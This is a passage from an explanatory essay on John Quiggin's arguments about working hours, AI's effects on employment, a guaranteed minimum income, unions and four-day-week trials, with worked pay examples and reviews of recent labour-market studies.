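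Much work is not purely mental. Nurses, electricians and childcare workers do things that a chatbot can't, and many customers prefer to deal with a person. But if millions of office workers moved into those jobs, they would push down wages there too. The case for mass job loss is therefore strong if AI becomes able to do nearly all mental work cheaply and reliably. That doesn't mean mass job loss will happen within five years, but Quiggin's appeal to the past 250 years can't rule it out.

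### Young workers and total employment

Payroll records give the clearest sign of harm so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied millions of American workers whose employers use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and followed employment by age up to July 2025. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to employment in the least exposed. Older workers in the exposed occupations saw no such decline.

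The 13% decline is relative to other workers, not the share of jobs that disappeared. If employment falls by 6% in one group and rises by 8% in another, the first has fallen by 13% relative to the second. The comparison is between young workers in exposed jobs and other workers at the same firm, so it allows for anything that affects the whole firm, such as a bad year or a general hiring freeze. It cannot fully exclude causes that affect only the exposed jobs. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which may have hurt junior programmers more than their colleagues.

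Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, before and after the technology arrived. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average but had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. The people surveyed already had jobs, so the study is less informative about people whom employers never hired.

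In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel and colleagues found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. They compared how quickly the mix of occupations was changing with the pace of change when computers and the internet spread. The mix had changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's launch than in the early internet years, but the faster change had begun before the launch.

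*Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), by the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory, similarly found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. It did find tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations.

These results are compatible, because a serious loss of jobs among young workers in some occupations would barely change national employment. If people aged 22 to 25 made up 8% of the workforce and a fifth of them worked in the most exposed occupations, losing 13% of those jobs would reduce total employment by about 0.2%. The studies mostly cover the years before companies could hand whole tasks to AI agents, so they may understate the effect of current tools.

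The data so far support Quiggin's claim that there has been no jobs apocalypse. His focus on layoffs is less helpful, because the people most likely to be harmed first are those who were never hired. They resemble the would-be drivers in his 2017 forecast, but the jobs they would have taken may already be declining faster than the 2–3% a year he had in mind.

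## Whether gains from technology can become shorter working hours

A firm that needs less labour can cut everybody's hours instead of dismissing people or no longer hiring young ones. Suppose a firm employs 100 people for 40 hours a week, and new software lets it produce the same output with 10% less labour. It now needs 3,600 hours of work a week instead of 4,000, which it can get from 90 people working 40 hours each or 100 people working 36.

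| What the firm does | Staff | Hours each | Hourly pay | Weekly pay | Weekly wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 40 | $50.00 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Cuts jobs | 90 | 40 | $50.00 | $2,000 | $180,000 |
| Cuts hours, keeps weekly pay | 100 | 36 | $55.56 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Cuts hours, keeps hourly pay | 100 | 36 | $50.00 | $1,800 | $180,000 |
| Cuts hours, splits the gain | 100 | 36 | $52.78 | $1,900 | $190,000 |

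Output per hour has risen by 11%. Keeping weekly pay at $2,000 for 36 hours also means raising hourly pay by 11%, so the staff receive the whole productivity gain and the owner makes no extra profit. If the software costs $5,000 a week, the owner is worse off. Dismissing ten people instead would save $20,000 a week in wages. Owners therefore have good reason to resist a shorter week on full pay, and whether the staff get one depends largely on their bargaining power.

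### Why hours stopped falling

In "The Golden Age", his 2012 essay for Aeon, Quiggin argues that the leisure Keynes predicted has not arrived because of politics. In a passage reproduced by the blog Big Sky Ideas (2013), he writes that progress towards shorter hours has halted, at least in the English-speaking world, and has reversed for many workers. He attributes this to market liberalism, the policy of relying more on markets and less on public provision. BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, summarises his argument as one about inequality, in which policy decisions steered the gains from growth to people at the top.

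Inequality affects whether working hours can fall, because most people can afford to work less only if their hourly pay rises. In a May 2012 Five Books interview, *The best books on Utopia*, Quiggin said that real wages for high-school-educated workers in the United States had not risen since the 1970s.

Quiggin argues that well-paid Americans work long hours because their society makes long hours a condition of belonging. He describes couples with two high incomes who both work long hours while raising children, and a huge number of people at the other end of the income scale who have no job. He argues that everyone could be better off if households shared work more equally and people spread it more evenly over their lives.

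American health insurance is an example of an institution that keeps working hours long. In *Work and beyond* (2014), Quiggin responded to Republican claims that Barack Obama's health reform would eliminate 2.5 million jobs. He pointed out that many Americans got insurance through their employer, so fear of losing it made them work longer than they wanted and stopped them from changing jobs. Much of the forecast loss therefore came from people choosing to work less once they could buy insurance elsewhere. When a reader asked for evidence that these people would be better off, Quiggin replied that detailed evidence about future responses is hard to find.

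The timing does not fit his explanation very well. American hours stopped falling about a decade before Ronald Reagan took office, while British men's hours kept falling through the market-liberal decades that began with Margaret Thatcher. Market liberalism may have slowed the decline in some countries, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

### Housework, care and retirement

Quiggin told Five Books that Keynes also forgot about housework, having not considered who was going to clean the toilet and certainly not planning to do it himself. In "The Golden Age" he credits the washing machines, vacuum cleaners and dishwashers of the 1950s with eliminating a huge amount of drudgery. A reader of *The golden age* (2012), the Crooked Timber post announcing the essay, objected that these appliances had increased the hours spent on housework because people came to expect cleaner homes.

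Quiggin did not answer in that thread, but he accepts part of the point in another post, "Housework in Utopia". Afflictor's *Social Standards Inherited From The Days Of Cheap Servant Labor* quotes his view that people still keep up standards of cleanliness that date from the days of cheap servants and go well beyond what hygiene requires. He also thinks household technology made little progress for about forty years after the 1950s, with the microwave oven as the only significant innovation.

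The evidence supports the reader for the early decades. Vanek (1974) found in *Time Spent in Housework* that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. A washing machine saves time on each load, but a family can use up that time by washing clothes more often.

Housework did fall later. Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, found that between 1965 and 2003 American men gained roughly six to nine hours of leisure a week and women four to eight. Women did more paid work, but their housework fell by more. The columnist Tim Harford draws on this research in a piece excerpted by the Washington Examiner, and also counts longer study and earlier retirement as gains.

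ConservativeHome's *Whatever happened to the fifteen hour working week* (2013) makes a similar point against Quiggin. It argues that the free time went to pensioners, students and people out of work because governments expanded universities, allowed early retirement on public pensions and trapped people on benefits. It therefore suggests that giving the state more power would be a poor remedy.

The description is largely right, at least about retirement. But British men's retirements grew longer mainly because men live longer, not because of decisions about public pensions. Governments and tribunals have also shortened the working week directly. In Australia, the standard week fell from 44 hours to 40 in 1948 and to 38 in the early 1980s, after union campaigns and rulings by industrial tribunals.

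A long retirement also doesn't give parents more time while their children are young. In a passage quoted by Hoyden About Town, Quiggin observes that successful careers demand the most work from people between the ages of 25 and 50, when their children need the most care.

### Whether people prefer income to time

Another explanation is that people could have had more leisure but preferred to buy things. Basu (2024), in *What Keynes Famous 1930 Essay Got Right and Wrong*, cites the economist Joseph Stiglitz's view that Keynes misjudged how much people would want to consume. Quiggin's interviewer at Five Books raised Paul Krugman's version with him, that "somehow greed always finds a way."

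Quiggin was not convinced. He accepted that many people get joy from possessions that would not have appealed to Keynes, such as a big flashy car. But he said Australians had worked harder in the 1990s because a terrible recession made them fear for their jobs, and had slacked off in the following decade, when times were good. He took complaints about Australia's poor productivity as a sign that workers had regained some of their leisure.

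That is thin evidence, because productivity growth also slowed as mining companies hired people for huge projects that had yet to produce anything. The contrast between French and American working hours is better evidence for Quiggin, but it isn't conclusive, because higher French taxes make an extra hour of work less worthwhile.

Quiggin's better argument is that huge mortgages kept Australians working and made them more focused on money, and that an individual can't easily opt out. If one couple cuts its hours, a couple that didn't will outbid it for a house. If all couples cut their hours, they can all bid less and the same people may get the same houses. So people can choose long hours while wishing that everyone worked less. The argument applies mainly to things in limited supply, such as land near good jobs and schools, and doesn't explain why people work to pay for restaurant meals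 or foreign holidays.

### What Quiggin wants from a utopia

Because individuals cannot easily change these arrangements alone, Quiggin thinks the left needs a utopia, a picture of a better society that people would want to work towards. He told Five Books that the left had once inspired people with such visions but was now mostly trying to hold off the right.

Quiggin's utopia does not require a change in human nature. He cites Britain's National Health Service, which fairly suddenly ended the threat of financial ruin from illness and then survived decades of market liberalism. The aim is to free people to pursue their own projects, such as restoring old cars, running triathlons or reading a lot. He thinks that if society needed only 15 to 20 hours of work a week from each person, most people would do it without powerful managers or large financial incentives.

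Wikipedia, to which Quiggin contributes, is some evidence for his view, because volunteers built it in about a decade. However, writing about a favourite subject is much more appealing than working a night shift in a nursing home. Quiggin admitted that he liked the idea of utopia more than working out the details. He later supplied some in *Socialist utopia 2050*, which follows Ali, a typical thirty-year-old in an Australia where everything has gone as well as could reasonably be hoped.

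### A guaranteed minimum income

The first step Quiggin proposes in "The Golden Age" is a return to the social democratic programme of the postwar decades. Its key elements include more generous parental leave, better health and education services, and a guaranteed minimum income for everyone, whether or not they have paid work. People who can afford to refuse a bad job are in a better position to ask for shorter hours.

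He says such an income can last only if work becomes pleasant enough that those who do it don't mind supporting those who choose not to, and if the payment doesn't trap people in idleness and despair. Big Sky Ideas doubts that most people would pay for this without some agreement about what a good life is, and considers the rest of the programme a return to the debates of the 1980s.

Quiggin's later proposals are meant to reduce that resentment. In *GMI + JG = paid work as a choice for all* (2018), he combines a minimum income with a jobs guarantee, so that people could live decently without paid work but anyone who wanted a job could have one. For the medium term he favours the economist Tony Atkinson's "participation income", which goes to people who make some social contribution, such as volunteering, study or childcare. This follows from his argument in *Work and beyond* that society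 should reduce total hours and count more kinds of contribution as work. In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, *Liveable Income Guarantee Policy Paper*, by Quiggin, Klein and colleagues, proposed a similar scheme for Australia.

Readers of the 2018 post asked who would decide what counts as a contribution, and what would happen to people who made none. These are serious problems, because if such people get nothing, the income is no longer guaranteed, and if they get the full amount, the requirement to contribute means little. Another reader asked who would clean the toilets, and others suggested paying cleaners more or having everyone take a turn. A minimum income ought to raise pay for unpleasant work, though customers and taxpayers would have to cover the increase.

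Cost also limits how many people can receive an adequate basic income. In *Why we should put 'basic' before 'universal'* (2017), Quiggin argues for starting with an adequate payment to people in need and extending it to others later. One contribution to the discussion there considers a British basic income of about £70 a week, which would be too little for a household without work to live on. Paying that to 50 million adults would cost £182 billion a year, enough to give the poorest 10 million £350 a week each.

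An American experiment suggests that a guaranteed income reduces working hours only slightly. Vivalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 1,000 people on low incomes who were chosen by lottery to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group who received $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their leisure time increased more than their time on any other activity. A permanent payment might have a larger effect, because people would not need to keep a job to support themselves after the payments ended.

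### Unions or a minimum income

One reader of *The golden age* thought Quiggin had chosen the wrong first step. The reader argued that strong unions used to secure productivity gains for workers and would again win both higher pay and shorter hours. Quiggin did not reply there, but four months earlier he had told Five Books that any return to shorter hours had to include more bargaining power for workers and a recovery of union rights and membership.

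The reader is probably right about people who already have jobs. In the firm with 100 staff, a minimum income would help any of them resign, but the rest would still have to persuade the owner to accept a 36-hour week. A union can threaten to stop all the work at once. It can also negotiate for a whole industry, so that a firm with shorter hours isn't undercut by a rival that dismissed a tenth of its staff and lowered its prices. Unions do much less for carers, the unemployed and young people who haven't been hired, but a minimum income would reach them directly.

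Quiggin acknowledged that the last period of strong unions ended in an inflationary spiral in the 1970s, and said that the left had to learn from that failure. In the worked example, a shorter week could avoid such a spiral. If hourly pay and output per hour both rise by 11%, the labour cost of each product stays the same and the firm has no new reason to raise prices. It would have a reason if hourly pay rose faster than output per hour, as would happen if staff won a 36-hour week on full pay before the software made them more productive.

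### AI and the working week

AI has renewed interest in sharing work. The American economist Alex Tabarrok points out that 40% unemployment and a three-day week involve about the same amount of work. If 100 people work five days a week, they do 500 days of work in total. That falls to 300 if 40 of them lose their jobs, or if they all work three days instead. The unemployment would be a disaster, but the three-day week could be very pleasant, so a great deal depends on how society distributes the work and the income.

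The arithmetic holds only if workers can do one another's jobs, and work is much easier to share within an occupation than across a whole economy. If AI does most of the programming but little of the nursing, hospitals cannot shorten nurses' hours by giving shifts to programmers.

Dean Baker, another American economist, has long made a related argument. A reader of *Work and beyond* summarised it in 2014 as saying that higher productivity should reduce both labour shortages and the need to work, if the gains reach everyone. Greg Jericho doubts that the gains will reach everyone on their own, given the record of Australian wages.

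Dan Schawbel, who researches workplaces, argues that AI will not shorten the working week. An employee who finishes a report in half the time usually gets another to write, much as families with washing machines washed more clothes. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study of chatbots, most users said they spent the time they saved on other work.

Schawbel is probably right about what will happen if nobody changes the rules. The other three arguments can still be right, because they concern what AI makes possible and who would have to act. The Danish users saved 3% of their working time, or about 70 minutes in a 40-hour week, which other tasks can easily fill. Even if AI saved enough time for a day off, workers would not get one until an employer, a union or a government decided that they should.

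### A trial of the four-day week

Some employers have committed to shorter hours first and then looked for ways to raise productivity. In *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025) studied 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries, including Australia, Britain and the United States. The organisations spent about eight weeks reorganising work, for example by cutting unnecessary meetings, and then reduced hours for six months without reducing pay. The researchers surveyed staff before and after, and compared them with 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours.

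Employees in the trial worked about five hours a week less on average. They reported less burnout, higher job satisfaction, and better mental and physical health, while the comparison group did not improve in these ways. People whose hours fell by eight or more a week benefited most. Better sleep, less fatigue and a stronger sense of being able to do their job well accounted for much of the gain.

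The study is much weaker evidence about productivity. Someone who goes from 39 hours a week to 34 must produce about 15% more per hour to get the same amount done, and the researchers did not measure output independently. In a British trial in 2022, 56 of 61 companies kept the shorter week afterwards, so their managers presumably saw no serious loss. But these companies had volunteered, and a firm that expects a shorter week to fail is unlikely to sign up. The comparison companies were not chosen at random, and staff who hoped to keep their day off had a reason to give favourable answers.

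Cutting meetings is also easier in an office than in a hospital or a shop, which must be staffed whenever it is open. A ward that cuts its nurses' week from 40 hours to 32 on the same weekly pay needs 25% more nurses to cover the same shifts, so its wage bill also rises by 25%.
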